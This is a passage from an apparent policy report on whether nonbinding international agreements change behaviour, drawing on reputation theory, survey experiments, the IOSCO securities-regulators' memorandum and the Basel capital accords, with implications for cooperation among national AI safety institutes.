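This objection can change the outcome of the worked example. If a breach affects only a quarter of the party's future dealings, L falls from 2 to 0.5. Even with an 80% chance that others notice, the expected loss is only 3.6, so the party breaks a promise it would have kept if it had a single reputation.

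Guzman replies that separate reputations can make the incentive stronger in some areas. If only trade decisions affect a country's reputation in trade, each of those decisions affects it more. A country that hopes to sign more trade agreements then has a strong reason to keep its existing ones, though it may have little reason to keep its environmental promises. In a 2008 book he added that a breach also damages a country's reputation in other areas, but does less damage in areas less related to the breach.

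Downs and Jones also conclude that reputation matters, "just not so much as some might like." Both sides would expect it to work best within one field, among parties that want to keep cooperating there.

Their objection also seems weaker for a specialised agency than for a state. A state that breaks a promise on trade can still find willing partners in defence, fishing and many other fields. A safety institute works in a single field with a few foreign counterparts, so a reputation confined to AI testing applies to most of its work abroad.

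Downs and Jones argue that new states care more about reputation because they have no record in any area, and partners are likely to test them on minor agreements first. If the same is true of new agencies, a modest memorandum could serve as a trial. This fits the Justice Department lawyer's description of nonbinding agreements as trust-building exercises.

### Whose reputation is at stake

Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, makes a different objection. In Guzman's theory, reputation belongs to the state, but governments decide whether to keep promises, and they don't bear all of the state's future losses. A government that expects to leave office in two years has little reason to care about losses after that.

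In the worked example, a government that counts only the next two periods loses 2 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 3.4, from a noticed breach, instead of 18. It would break the promise even if it were certain that others would notice. Brewster adds that a government's concern for the future varies during its time in office. A president may care more about the country's reputation in the first year than during a re-election campaign, and a dictator facing a revolt may not care at all.

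The audience also knows that governments change. Brewster discusses the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay, which many commentators thought had damaged the United States' reputation. If foreign governments blamed that administration's own views, its successor could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed American voters, the repair would take several elections. If they blamed the powers that the constitution gives a president in wartime, no single administration could do much about the damage, so none would have much reason to try.

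Guzman and Meyer accept that it is unsettled whether a reputation belongs to a state or a government. They reply that the answer affects how strongly reputation encourages compliance, but not whether it does. This is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the effect open, which is one of Brewster's main complaints. When the United States raised steel tariffs in 2002 in breach of trade rules, Guzman's theory could have supported a claim that the damage to the country's reputation was very large or close to zero, so neither outcome could have tested the theory.

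Brewster also doubts that partners would carry out the punishment. Countries that exclude a member for missing its emissions target make climate change harder to solve. The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would have a similar problem if they excluded an institute that withheld results, because they would lose its staff and its access to models. But a member could respond more mildly, perhaps by sharing less with that institute. According to the foreword to the *Symposium on Andrew Guzman's How International Law Works*, another contributor, Thompson, is more optimistic than Brewster and argues that reputation and other factors give states substantial incentives to enforce agreements, especially those with many members.

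Brewster's argument applies in an unusual way to agencies, where career officials may stay through several governments and so could care about an institute's reputation for longer than the ministers above them. But ministers control the institute's budget and mandate, so a new government could abandon a promise that the staff wanted to keep. Foreign partners might then still trust the staff but expect less from the institute.

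### What experiments have found

Guzman and Meyer's argument relies on the claim that breaking a nonbinding promise damages a reputation less than breaking a binding one. They present this claim as the consensus among scholars and don't measure it. There is little experimental evidence, and most of it comes from surveys of voters, while the theory is mainly about future partners.

Wallace, a political scientist, came closest to a direct test with a 2010 survey of 6,101 people in the United States about torture. Chicago Policy Review's *Who Cares if We Violate the Geneva Convention?* explains that he separated three features of an international rule: whether it was binding, how precise it was, and whether a third party could enforce it. Whether the rule was binding made little difference to support for torture, while precision and outside enforcement mattered more. In an earlier experiment,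 information about international law had reduced support for torture by 10 percentage points among liberals, with no clear effect among conservatives.

This is some evidence against the assumption that legal force adds much. But Wallace asked whether people supported torture, not whether they would punish a leader for breaking a promise. Many people also have strong moral views about torture but not about how two agencies test software.

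There is better evidence that breaking a voluntary pledge can hurt a politician. In *Do Pledges Bind?*, Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) studied national targets under the Paris climate agreement, which governments set for themselves and which carry no formal penalty. In late 2022, they asked 2,013 American adults to choose between two imaginary presidential candidates, ten times each. The candidates differed at random on twelve characteristics, including age, party and tax policy. Some promised to meet a US emissions pledge, and others said they would not, in order to keep energy from fossil fuels cheap.

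Rejecting the pledge reduced a candidate's expected vote share by 6 percentage points. The loss was 13 points among Democrats, while Republicans slightly favoured candidates who rejected the pledge. Some of the loss probably came from people who wanted stronger climate policy and didn't care much about the promise itself.

Casler and colleagues tried to separate the two in another experiment. Everyone read about a president whose policies were good for the climate, and some also read that these policies would probably help the country meet its climate goals. The people given this extra information approved of the president more. This suggests that the pledge itself mattered, although the information may also have made the policies sound more effective.

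They also analysed about 95,000 short clips of television news and found that those mentioning the Paris Agreement were 10 percentage points more likely to contain words such as "target", "meet" or "fail". They argue that a clear target helps voters see who has missed it, and suggest that politicians may face milder consequences for breaking vague pledges. This agrees with Wallace's finding on precision, though neither study tested promises that agencies make to each other.

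Foreign governments may be able to make it harder for another government to break a promise by appealing to its voters. Tingley and Tomz found in survey experiments on national samples (*The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*) that criticism from foreign countries made Americans more supportive of complying with the Paris Agreement. The size of the effect depended on how the criticized country had behaved. But public support doesn't always change policy, and Casler and colleagues cite research that found only weak and inconsistent links between the two.

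None of these experiments measures how much future cooperation an agency would lose by breaking a nonbinding promise to another agency. Researchers could test this better by describing the same broken promise to foreign officials, telling only some of them that it was binding, and asking what they would still be willing to share with the agency that broke it.

### Vague promises and partly secret work

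Few voters are likely to know what an AI safety institute has promised, so the penalty from voters that Casler and colleagues measured would hardly apply. The audience that matters is mostly other institutes and the companies whose models they test. These observers know the subject well and deal with each other repeatedly, which should give an institute more reason to protect its reputation by keeping its promises. The wording of the agreements and the secrecy of the institutes' work weaken that reason.

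Vague wording makes a breach hard to recognise. The memorandum between the UK and US institutes, for example, promises only to explore staff exchanges. The chance that a partner would recognise a breach (p) is therefore close to zero, and even a very large loss of reputation (L) gives an institute no reason to do more. Exceptions, such as the memorandum's exception for contracts, have a similar effect. They lead a partner to expect that the other institute will hold some information back, and in Guzman's model an institute loses no reputation by doing what others expect.

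Secrecy can hide even a clear breach, because a partner can't complain that a finding was withheld if it doesn't know the finding exists. If it does find out, a confidentiality agreement may prevent it from showing the evidence to anyone else. Reputation among third parties is therefore likely to be a weaker reason to keep a promise than reciprocity between two institutes that work together closely. Staff who run a joint test can see what the other side contributed, and can contribute less next time if it did too little.

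If institutes keep nonbinding promises to protect their reputations, we would expect them to hold meetings, run joint tests on public models and use common formats, because these are easy to do and partners can see them. We would expect them to be least reliable about sharing findings that embarrass a domestic company or their own government, because keeping that promise is difficult and a breach is easy to hide. But institutes would probably do the easy things even if they didn't care about their reputations, so a long record of joint work is weak evidence that reputation matters.

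Stronger evidence would be an institute keeping a promise that is precise, visible to its partners and hard to keep. For instance, an institute might promise to give its partners every serious finding about a domestic company's model within thirty days. If it kept that promise while its own government was pressing it not to, reputation or reciprocity would be a plausible explanation. Neither the Seoul Statement nor the public note on the UK–US memorandum contains such a promise.

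## Information sharing between regulators: evidence from securities agencies

Agencies may act on a nonbinding agreement for reasons other than reputation. Officials who meet regularly learn each other's methods, train each other's staff and exchange favours. Researchers call regular, direct cooperation between agencies of different states a transgovernmental network. Securities regulators, the agencies that police stock markets, form one of the best-studied networks. Their 2002 memorandum of understanding on sharing evidence of fraud has no legal force, but there is good evidence that it affected which companies regulators took action against and where investors put their money.

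### How agencies influence each other without sanctions

Officials in a network can't give each other orders, but at home they can investigate companies, impose fines and write rules. Slaughter (2004), in *A New World Order*, argues that this combination makes networks strong, because members only need to persuade another official, who can then use the powers of a national government.

Much of the persuasion happens through training. In the early 2000s the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) trained hundreds of foreign regulators a year in its own approach, and the Environmental Protection Agency offered foreign regulators more than 20 courses. American antitrust agencies stationed staff abroad for months or years, in countries including Poland and New Zealand. Raustiala's *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002), on which Slaughter draws heavily, calls this regulatory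 export, meaning that rules and practices spread from stronger agencies to weaker ones. A securities regulator told Raustiala that the SEC's contacts abroad spread the "regulatory gospel" of American law.

Both sides benefit. The SEC can pursue fraud more easily if foreign agencies have similar powers, so when a partner lacked one of these powers, the SEC generally asked it to seek new legislation. Many of the countries receiving help were building a regulator from scratch and wanted a model that their officials could defend to their superiors. Training can also supply the capacity that the managerial school says governments often lack.

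Drawing on economics, Raustiala also argues that a regulator gains more from a mutual-help arrangement as more regulators join it, just as a telephone becomes more useful as more people own one. This gives both strong and weak agencies a reason to take part and to make their methods compatible.

But Slaughter concedes that there was no good evidence on how far national rules had converged, or on whether networks were the cause. Selection is a problem, because a country that already wants American-style securities law is more likely to ask for American training. The evidence that contact affects whether regulators sign agreements is somewhat better. In *Network Relationships and Standard Adoption*, Van der Heijden and Schalk (2019) followed the ties among 109 securities regulators from 2002 to 2015 and found that adoption of the 2002 memorandum spread through those ties.

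Regulators also help each other because they expect help in return. According to an SEC staff outline (2004), the commission asked foreign regulators for assistance 309 times in fiscal year 2003 and responded to 344 requests from abroad. When the SEC decides whether to help a foreign agency, US law requires it to consider whether that agency has agreed to help in return.

### Why securities regulators wanted a memorandum

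Suppose someone uses a foreign bank account to trade in New York on inside information. The SEC can see the trade, but it has no power to make the bank name the account's owner. Only the regulator in the bank's country might have that power.

Before 2002, the SEC had few good ways to request information from abroad. An American court could send a formal request to a foreign court, but it went through diplomatic channels and could take years. Treaties on legal assistance mainly cover criminal cases, and most securities investigations are civil. From the 1980s, regulators also signed memoranda with individual foreign counterparts. In some of the early ones, the two regulators acknowledged that neither had the legal authority to share information and stated only that they intended to get that authority.

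Domestic laws were often the main obstacle. Bank secrecy laws hid the names of account holders. Some countries had blocking statutes, which make it a crime to give certain information to foreign officials. Others would help only if the suspected conduct was also illegal under their laws, or if their own regulator had an interest in the case.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments wanted to trace terrorist money, and political support for sharing financial information grew quickly. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide association of securities regulators, set up a special project team. In May 2002 its members endorsed the Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding.

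### From application to request

Before a regulator can sign the memorandum, it has to show that it has the legal power to do what the text describes. *Outsourcing and third-party relationships* (Silvers, 2021), a letter to the Financial Stability Board with two of Silvers's studies attached, includes a hypothetical timeline based on actual applicants.

In one example, a regulator comes under pressure to join in January 2010, perhaps from its parliament, the International Monetary Fund or other regulators. It reviews its powers and finds that bank secrecy rules would stop it from sharing records. In March the government proposes a law to fix this. The regulator applies in April and answers a detailed questionnaire about its powers. A verification team, usually nine people from regulators around the world, studies the answers and writes a recommendation. A screening group then discusses the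 case at one of its two meetings a year. It can accept the applicant, ask for more information or require further changes to the law, and either of the last two can add another six months. The new law takes effect in January 2011 and the regulator signs in February. The median time from application to signature was about 14 months.

Although the memorandum is nonbinding, legislatures had to amend their laws before their regulators could sign it. Much of its effect may therefore come before regulators sign.

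Once two regulators have signed, either can ask the other for bank records, brokerage records, the names of people who ultimately own an account, and information in the other's files. The regulator that receives the request uses its own legal powers to obtain the material. The requesting regulator must keep the material confidential but may use it to enforce securities law, including in court. Neither can refuse a request just because the conduct would be legal in its own country.

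The memorandum had eight signatories in its first year and 129 by October 2022, according to IOSCO (2022). Requests rose almost a hundredfold, from 56 in 2003 to 5,532 in 2021. Some of the increase came from having more members, because eight regulators form 28 pairs and 129 form 8,256.

Cooperation also grew by less than this increase. In fiscal 2003 the SEC alone made 309 requests by all routes, several times more than all the signatories together made under the memorandum that year. Many later requests probably replaced ones that regulators would have sent under older agreements or through informal contacts. By 2017 the total under the memorandum had reached 4,803, of which the SEC made fewer than 600. For the SEC, the change looks more like a doubling than a hundredfold increase. Regulators that had few bilateral agreements may have gained more.

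The multilateral memorandum changed how the SEC makes agreements. In *Cooperative Arrangements With Foreign Regulators*, the SEC says its staff now strongly recommend a new bilateral memorandum only if the partner can offer more help than the multilateral one requires, such as compelling witnesses to testify.

### The cost of staying out

Joining was legally voluntary, but IOSCO gradually increased the pressure to join. In 2005 it resolved that all members should sign, or commit to signing, by January 2010. The International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board also consider membership when they assess a country's financial system.

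By September 2013, 97 of the 125 eligible members had signed IOSCO's Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding. *Iosco Strengthens Cross-Border Cooperation* (Flanagan, 2013) reports that IOSCO then decided to put more pressure on the remaining 28. Over the next 12 months, they would lose the right to nominate candidates for leadership positions, their places on policy committees and their votes. A regulator must now sign to qualify for full membership.

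Some countries added penalties of their own. India required foreign investors in its shares and mutual funds to come from a country whose regulator had signed the memorandum or had a bilateral agreement with India's regulator. A non-signatory's financial industry could therefore lose business, and its government is likely to care more about that than about a committee seat.

IOSCO took a gentler approach to the next version. IOSCO's *Resolution on the Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016) added six kinds of help:

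- audit papers
- telephone records
- internet subscriber records
- recordings of calls and messages held by regulated firms
- compelling a person to attend and, where the law allows, to testify
- freezing assets, or helping the other regulator to do so through the courts

The text gives a regulator seven working days to acknowledge a request and requires the regulator to explain any refusal in writing. But it can refuse on several grounds, including "public or national interest". Under the resolution, regulators that keep to the 2002 version will face no sanctions. IOSCO wants everyone to move to the enhanced version eventually, and ten of its new signatories took part in a ceremony in 2022.

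### Did signing change enforcement?

The clearest test is whether regulators caught more wrongdoing. Silvers (2020), in *Cross-border cooperation between securities regulators*, studied 1,652 foreign companies listed in the United States between 1995 and 2010. For each year a company was in the data, he recorded whether the SEC took action against it, which gave 14,592 observations.

| Had the company's home regulator applied to join? | Observations | SEC actions | Rate |
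| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | 8,292 | 52 | 0.63% |
| Yes | 6,300 | 121 | 1.92% |

The rate roughly tripled, but the raw comparison is unreliable because the SEC was becoming more active anyway. It took action against two foreign companies in 1995 and 24 in 2005, and Congress passed a major law against corporate fraud between those years. Silvers therefore also compared each country with itself over time and removed changes common to all countries in a given year. He controlled for company size, share performance and recent private lawsuits, partly to distinguish an increase in enforcement from an increase in fraud.

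After these adjustments, the odds of SEC action were 2.18 times as high once the home regulator had applied. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Starting from the raw rate of 0.63%:

- odds before: 0.0063 / 0.9937 ≈ 0.0063
- odds after: 0.0063 × 2.18 ≈ 0.0138
- probability after: 0.0138 / 1.0138 ≈ 1.4%

This amounts to about seven extra cases a year per 1,000 companies, a little over half of the raw increase. It belongs at the highest of the four levels of effect because a government agency made different decisions.

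Silvers gives several reasons to think that selection doesn't explain the result. The political push came from concern about terrorist financing and had little to do with foreign companies on US exchanges. The date of joining often depended on obscure secrecy laws and on how busy the verification team was. Countries that joined late saw increases similar to those in countries that joined early. He also ran tests with artificially shifted joining dates, and the results were consistent with an increase at the real dates.

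These arguments are fairly convincing, but they don't make the joining dates random. After 2001 many governments were also under pressure to cooperate on financial crime in other ways. A government that relaxed its secrecy laws in response could have become more helpful to the SEC even without the memorandum. Silvers's estimate also combines the effect of signing with the effect of the legal reforms that came with it, and the study can't separate the two. He replies that the memorandum motivated the reforms, and the entry requirements make this more plausible than it would be for an agreement that anyone could sign.

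### Did investors notice?

If regulators could catch more fraud across borders, foreign shares should have become safer to trade. The same study measures this with the bid–ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share. Dealers widen the gap when they fear that the person they are trading with knows something they don't.

Silvers used about 1.1 million quarterly observations of shares around the world from 2000 to 2014. He compared shares trading outside their company's home country with purely domestic shares in the same market and quarter, before and after the two countries' regulators both joined. A recession or a new trading system should affect both groups, so it would mostly cancel out. In his main tests, spreads on the foreign shares narrowed by 25–35%. The raw average fell from about 1.15% of the share price to 0.80%.

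As with Article VIII, some of the change came before the signature. Spreads began to narrow about three quarters before the second regulator signed. Applicants often had to change their laws before signing, and investors could see them do it, so the early narrowing need not be a sign of selection. The timing alone can't rule out other causes.

The results for blocking statutes are more informative. In one comparison, spreads fell by 41% where the company's home country had a blocking statute and the country where the share traded did not, and by about 35% where neither country had one. Spreads showed no clear change where the country of trading had one. If the memorandum works by removing legal obstacles to sharing evidence, it should matter most where the home regulator faced the biggest obstacles. A general improvement in world markets wouldn't obviously produce this pattern.

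*Regulatory cooperation and foreign portfolio investment* (Lang, Maffett and colleagues, 2020) used the holdings of mutual funds around the world to compare companies that were also listed in the United States with companies from the same country that were not. The memorandum increased the SEC's ability to police the US-listed companies but not the others. After the home regulator signed, foreign investment in the US-listed companies rose by $110 billion relative to the others. Because both groups came from the same country, a general rise in that country's appeal can't easily explain the difference. Chicago Booth's *When Financial Regulators Cooperate, Foreign Investors Benefit* adds that the effect was particularly strong in countries that had lacked a working relationship with the SEC. Long-term investors increased their holdings more than twice as much as short-term ones.

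*Does regulatory cooperation help integrate equity markets?* (Silvers, 2021) covers investment between pairs of countries from 2001 to 2017. A pair becomes linked only when both regulators have joined the memorandum. The United States joined in 2002, Japan in 2008 and Switzerland in 2010, so the United States and Japan were linked from 2008, and Switzerland and Japan from 2010. If Japanese shares became more attractive to everyone in 2010, American and Swiss investors would both buy more, and the method would not attribute that increase to the memorandum. It also removes any general rise in Swiss investment abroad, leaving only the change specific to the pair.

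By this method, a link was associated with an 11% rise in cross-border share ownership, and 78% of that rise came in the year of the link. Silvers used the older bilateral memoranda only as controls, because two countries often sign one when trade between their markets is already growing. He accepts that he can't rule out reverse causality or a missing factor. But to produce this result, a missing factor would have to affect particular pairs of countries in the years when they became linked, so it is a much smaller worry than in the Article VIII data.

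Silvers wrote or co-wrote all three studies, so they aren't independent replications. The requests are also confidential, so the studies measure cooperation only through its results. Even so, they found effects in the same direction using different data and comparison groups. This is much stronger evidence of an effect than a list of signatures or a count of requests.

### Where networks might fail

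Zaring (2009) did not expect the memorandum to work. In *What Makes Networks Effective*, a draft written before these studies appeared, he called such memoranda "slippery documents" that neither punished defection nor rewarded compliance. He argued that networks succeed when regulators would be worse off leaving or staying out. His main example was accounting standards. In the late 1980s the SEC abandoned IOSCO's attempt to write common standards, and the attempt collapsed. A separate body developed its own, which the European Union adopted in 2005. Once more than 100 countries required or allowed them, the SEC felt it had to accept them from foreign companies.

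The law professor Verdier argues more broadly in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), on the blog Opinio Juris, that regulators don't pursue the best policy for the world because they answer to their own governments and industries. When a common standard would help some countries more than others, regulators argue over who gains. Diplomats might settle such a dispute by offering something on another subject, such as trade, but a securities regulator has nothing else to offer. The regulators therefore weaken the standard, or powerful states impose the one they prefer. A regulator under pressure at home may later stop applying the standard, and the network can't make it continue. Verdier thinks this happened with bank capital rules.

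He expects networks to do well when interests converge, as in cooperation among developed markets against securities fraud. Some offshore financial centres have different interests because they attract business by offering secrecy.

IOSCO's history supports part of this. Largely the same regulators agreed to share evidence but failed to agree on a common accounting standard. Every regulator with fraud cases abroad benefits from help with them and can help others without adopting their rules, whereas a common accounting standard forces some regulators to give up their own.

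The offshore centres are a harder test because they have a conflict of interest, but many of them joined anyway. According to Silvers, Jersey's regulator joined in 2003, the Isle of Man's in 2005, Bermuda's and the British Virgin Islands' in 2007, Guernsey's and the Cayman Islands' in 2009, and the Bahamas' and Mauritius's in 2012.

The offshore centres had been under outside pressure to cooperate, however. In June 2000 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, named 15 jurisdictions as non-cooperative, and it kept updating the list. The International Monetary Fund was also assessing offshore centres. This fits Verdier's observation that cooperation with them involved coercion by powerful countries. But he seems to have been too pessimistic about what a network can do on its own, since IOSCO later took votes and committee seats away from members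 that refused to sign.

Silvers points out in his letter that refusing to cooperate can become more rewarding as more countries cooperate, because people who want to avoid scrutiny have fewer places to go. Raustiala's telephone argument therefore holds for a regulator that wants help with its own cases, but a secrecy haven may face the opposite incentive, which would be strongest for the last few havens unless they faced some penalty for refusing.

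Joining also doesn't prove that a regulator will share evidence it would rather withhold. China's regulator joined the 2002 memorandum in 2007, but American and Chinese authorities later clashed over access to companies' audit papers. The World Federation of Exchanges' *Political interference threatens advances in cross-border market regulation* describes discussions in the US government about barring foreign companies from American exchanges unless their country gave access. Only the enhanced memorandum lists audit papers, so this was not a clear breach of the 2002 text. It does suggest that an agreement to share one kind of evidence has little influence on a dispute over another. The enhanced memorandum might not settle such a dispute either, because it lets a regulator refuse on grounds of national interest.

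### What made this memorandum work

None of the studies separates the memorandum's features from each other, but four of them probably account for most of its success.

The securities regulators' agreement defines a service whose delivery can be checked, because a regulator that asks who owns a bank account either gets the name or doesn't. The UK and US AI institutes' promise to share information is too vague to check in this way.

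The most important feature may be that IOSCO also checks a regulator's legal powers before it joins. In its 2004 outline, the SEC called legal authority the most important element in whether regulators can cooperate, formally or informally. The SEC was already working with regulators in Austria, Guernsey and the Isle of Man without any memorandum, so cooperation required the power to obtain and hand over records but not a signed agreement. The IOSCO memorandum gave governments a reason to create that power where it was missing.

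Members keep a record of requests, and a monitoring group assesses how signatories perform. This makes it harder for a regulator to sign and then do nothing. The totals IOSCO published in 2022 are less useful to outsiders, since they don't show how many requests regulators refused or how long they took to answer.

Finally, members that don't sign lose votes under a 2013 IOSCO decision. Most members had already signed by then, so this penalty can't explain their choice, although the 2010 deadline and pressure from the International Monetary Fund may have contributed. The penalty probably mattered most for regulators whose governments had something to lose by cooperating. The enhanced memorandum requires more of its signatories and has no such penalty, so the number of those regulators that eventually sign it will be a good test of whether the penalty was necessary.

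## The Basel Committee: bank rules without legal force

Under the securities regulators' memorandum, agencies are asked to help with each other's investigations. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision asks more of its members, which are central banks and bank supervisors. They agree to make their countries' banks rely less on borrowed money, which can reduce those banks' profits and lose them customers. The Committee's standards have no legal force, but most countries with large banks have written them into law. Some governments, however, have delayed or weakened standards they helped to write.

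### How a Basel standard becomes a national rule

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, created the Committee at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt collapsed and left banks in other countries with losses. The Committee meets in Basel, Switzerland, now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, and decides by consensus.

Officials negotiate each standard. Quaglia (2019), in *The Politics of State Compliance with International ‘Soft Law’ in Finance*, points out that they usually have no specific mandate from their governments, unlike trade negotiators, and that no parliament ratifies the result. A bank has no duty to follow the standard until a national authority turns it into a rule. In the United States, three agencies do this: the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.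 They publish a proposal, take comments and vote on a final version. In the European Union, the European Parliament and the member governments have to agree on a law. A bank that then falls short is breaking domestic law, and its supervisor can punish it.

The central requirement is the capital ratio. Capital is roughly the part of a bank's funding that it has no obligation to repay, such as the money its shareholders put in and the profits it has kept. When borrowers default, capital absorbs the loss before depositors lose anything. The first accord, agreed in 1988 and now known as Basel I, set this minimum:

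capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

A bank therefore needs 8 of capital for every 100 of risk-weighted assets. The weighting makes safe assets count for less than their face value. For example, under the 1988 weights:

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loans to companies | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| Home mortgages | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Bonds of a rich country's government | 50 | 0% | 0 |
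| Total | 190 | | 100 |

This bank owned assets worth 190 and needed 8 of capital. At least half of that capital had to be Tier 1, the higher-quality kind, which included common shares. The rest could be Tier 2, which included debt that a failing bank repays only after most of its other debts.

The weights were crude. A loan to a thriving company and a loan to a struggling one both counted at 100%, so a bank could lend to the struggling company, charge it more interest and still report a ratio of 8% without holding extra capital. Lyngen (2012), in *Basel III*, cites Daniel Tarullo, later a governor of the Fed, who argued that the accord encouraged banks to move towards the riskiest assets in each category.

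### What the 1988 accord changed

Most Committee members adopted Basel I by its deadline, the end of 1992, and many countries outside the Committee copied it. A 1999 review for the Committee by Patricia Jackson and colleagues found that the average capital ratio at large banks in the Group of Ten rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. But the average was already above the 8% minimum in 1988, the year of the accord, and many banks therefore did not have to add capital. Investors may also have wanted banks to hold more capital after the losses of the 1980s, even without an accord.

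Ho's *Compliance with International Soft Law* (2002) compared 107 countries to find out what made a government likely to implement the accord. Market forces partly explained which governments did, which Ho takes as support for the reputational account of international law. Democracies were consistently more likely to implement it, one of the study's firmest results. Ho also found some evidence that corruption and divided government made implementation less likely.

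Ho also tested whether governments learn from banking crises and adopt stricter rules, but found that countries that had been through a crisis were less likely to implement the accord. The result doesn't show why. One plausible reason is that weakened banks would have had to raise capital or cut lending at an especially bad time, in which case the accord had the least influence on the banking systems that most needed it.

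Ho's study measures whether countries complied with the accord, not whether the accord changed what they did. All 107 countries faced the same accord, so none shows what governments would have done without it. The link with democracy is also hard to interpret, because democracies tend to be richer and have more developed financial systems, and a comparison between countries can't remove every such difference. Some governments also did not decide separately. Members of the European Community, for instance, implemented the accord through common directives, so counting each as a separate case overstates the evidence.

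A country can also implement the accord strictly or loosely. For the doctoral thesis *The effects of international soft law on state behaviour*, Quillin (2004) built a database of how 18 developed states interpreted the rules between 1988 and 2000. Most had implemented the accord in some form by 1991, and Quillin concludes that it may have given them a common minimum standard. But how strictly a state interpreted the accord tended to match how strict its capital rules had been before 1988. The exceptions mostly followed acute banking crises or pressure from private financial markets.

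This looks like a mild form of selection. Every state accepted the same text, but each tended to read it in the way closest to what it already did. The accord could still have had an effect. Suppose one country's old rules amounted to 5 of capital per 100 and another's to 9, and the accord moved them to 7 and 10. The first country's rules are still weaker, and its generous definitions leave it short of a true 8, but its banks now hold 2 more per 100 than before. We therefore can't infer how far each country moved from Quillin's finding about their order.

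Eighteen states are also few for a statistical test of several rival explanations. Quillin added case studies of the United States, France, Germany and Japan, which tended to support the statistical results. They also showed that tax law, accounting rules and the treatment of expected loan losses affect how much protection a given capital ratio provides. Two countries with identical capital rules could therefore have banks of very different strength.

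### Why governments accepted it

Basel I was costly for some countries, especially Japan and Germany, and researchers disagree about why they accepted it. It helps to write a government's choice as a simple condition. It adopts the standard if

M + B + S > D

- M is what its banks gain from investors who trust the standard
- B is the benefit of having the same rules as other countries
- S is the penalty that foreign governments would impose for refusing
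- D is the cost of changing the rules, including opposition from banks at home

Ho's account relies mainly on market pressure. If investors treat a capital ratio of 8% as a sign of safety, a bank from a country that ignores the accord may have to pay more to borrow. This would help explain why governments with no seat on the Committee adopted its rules. But investors can reward only what they can see, and the headline ratio is much easier to see than the quality of the capital behind it.

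In *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), the political scientists Oatley and Nabors argue that the accord began as a solution to an American political problem. As Lyngen recounts their argument, US banks had lent heavily to developing countries that could no longer pay. The US government first considered paying for International Monetary Fund credits, which the debtor countries would have used to repay the banks. Voters and Congress strongly opposed this because it would have moved taxpayers' money to commercial banks, and higher capital requirements were the obvious alternative.

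If the United States had raised its requirements alone, its banks, which already faced growing competition from Japanese and German banks, would have lost business to foreign rivals. An international standard avoided this by raising the rivals' costs too. The United States first agreed a common approach with the United Kingdom. The two governments then hinted that foreign banks might have to meet the same standard to buy banks in either country, or perhaps even to do business there. Japan and Germany, which had resisted, gave in.

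Oatley and Nabors conclude that the accord moved costs from American banks and voters to foreign banks, and that concern for international financial stability was not the motive. The threat is good evidence of pressure, but the terms fit their account less well. The accord let banks count 45% of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as Tier 2 capital, a large concession to Japanese banks during a stock market boom. Washington may have accepted this to get a deal, but the accord at first constrained Japanese banks much less than a plan to handicap them would have.

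A third group of scholars emphasises coordination among a few large players, which mostly concerns B. Suppose the benefit of matching another country's rules equals that country's share of the world market, and changing one's own rules costs 0.3. If the United States and the United Kingdom together have 80% of the market, everyone else gains 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 by adopting their rules. The two leaders would lose by adopting anyone else's, since 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. They can therefore keep their own rules whatever the others do, and the others do best to follow, even if nobody threatens them. But if two sides each have half of the market, either would gain 0.2 by switching and each would prefer the other to do it, so they could argue for years about whose rules to use.

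The three accounts are hard to separate because one large market produces all three pressures. It attracts banks that want investors' trust, makes common rules worth having, and gives its government something to withhold. Later events help somewhat. According to Lyngen, the United States and the United Kingdom cared less about uniform standards once their banks had rebuilt their capital, and Japan under-enforced the accord when its economy weakened. Both developments are easier to explain if pressure from the US and UK governments had been important than if investors alone had secured compliance.

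If the threat of exclusion persuaded Japan and Germany, Basel I is weak evidence that a nonbinding agreement can change behaviour without sanctions. The agreement still specified what they had to do to keep their access, but the sanction was in American and British law, and the Committee had no part in enforcing it.

### Complying in form only

Quaglia distinguishes three ways to comply with an international banking standard. A government can adopt a rule that matches it, supervisors can enforce that rule, and banks can behave as the standard intends. Her study, like most research on Basel, measures only whether governments adopt the rules. But a government can adopt a rule that supervisors don't enforce, while banks carry on much as before. The political scientist Andrew Walter calls this mock compliance.

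For example, suppose a bank has 8 of capital and 100 of risk-weighted assets, and borrowers will never repay 5 of its company loans. If the bank records the loss, its capital falls to 3 and its risk-weighted assets to 95, so its capital ratio is about 3.2%. If its supervisor lets it keep the loans on its books at full value, it still reports 8% under the same rule.

Japan is the usual example. Its stock market crashed after 1989, wiping out much of the unrealised gains its banks had counted as capital, and many of their property loans went bad. Full enforcement would have been extremely expensive, and Lyngen reports that Japan under-enforced the accord. Under pressure from their banks, many other national regulators also applied the accord loosely, accepting instruments as Tier 1 capital that seemed unlikely to absorb losses in a crisis. This let banks overstate their strength.

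A government has good reason to choose this kind of compliance, because it gets most of the credit for adopting the standard and avoids much of the burden, at least until a crisis reveals how little capital the banks have. In terms of the reputational model, outsiders rarely notice the breach. A list of countries that have adopted a Basel standard therefore overstates compliance.

### Why the later accords met more resistance

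Basel II, finalised in June 2004, was meant to fix the crude risk weights. It kept a minimum capital requirement and added closer review by supervisors and more disclosure to investors. It also let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were. The Fed had pressed for the new accord since 1998, and Alan Greenspan, its chairman, argued repeatedly that the old rules no longer suited the largest banks. Yet the United States had not implemented Basel II when the financial crisis began, and in September 2011 it was one of six countries still in the process of doing so.

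For Basel III, which the Committee issued in December 2010 in response to the crisis, the positions changed. Quaglia summarises the record like this:

| | Basel II | Basel III |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Not implemented before the crisis | Complied |
| European Union | Complied | "Materially non-compliant" with core parts |

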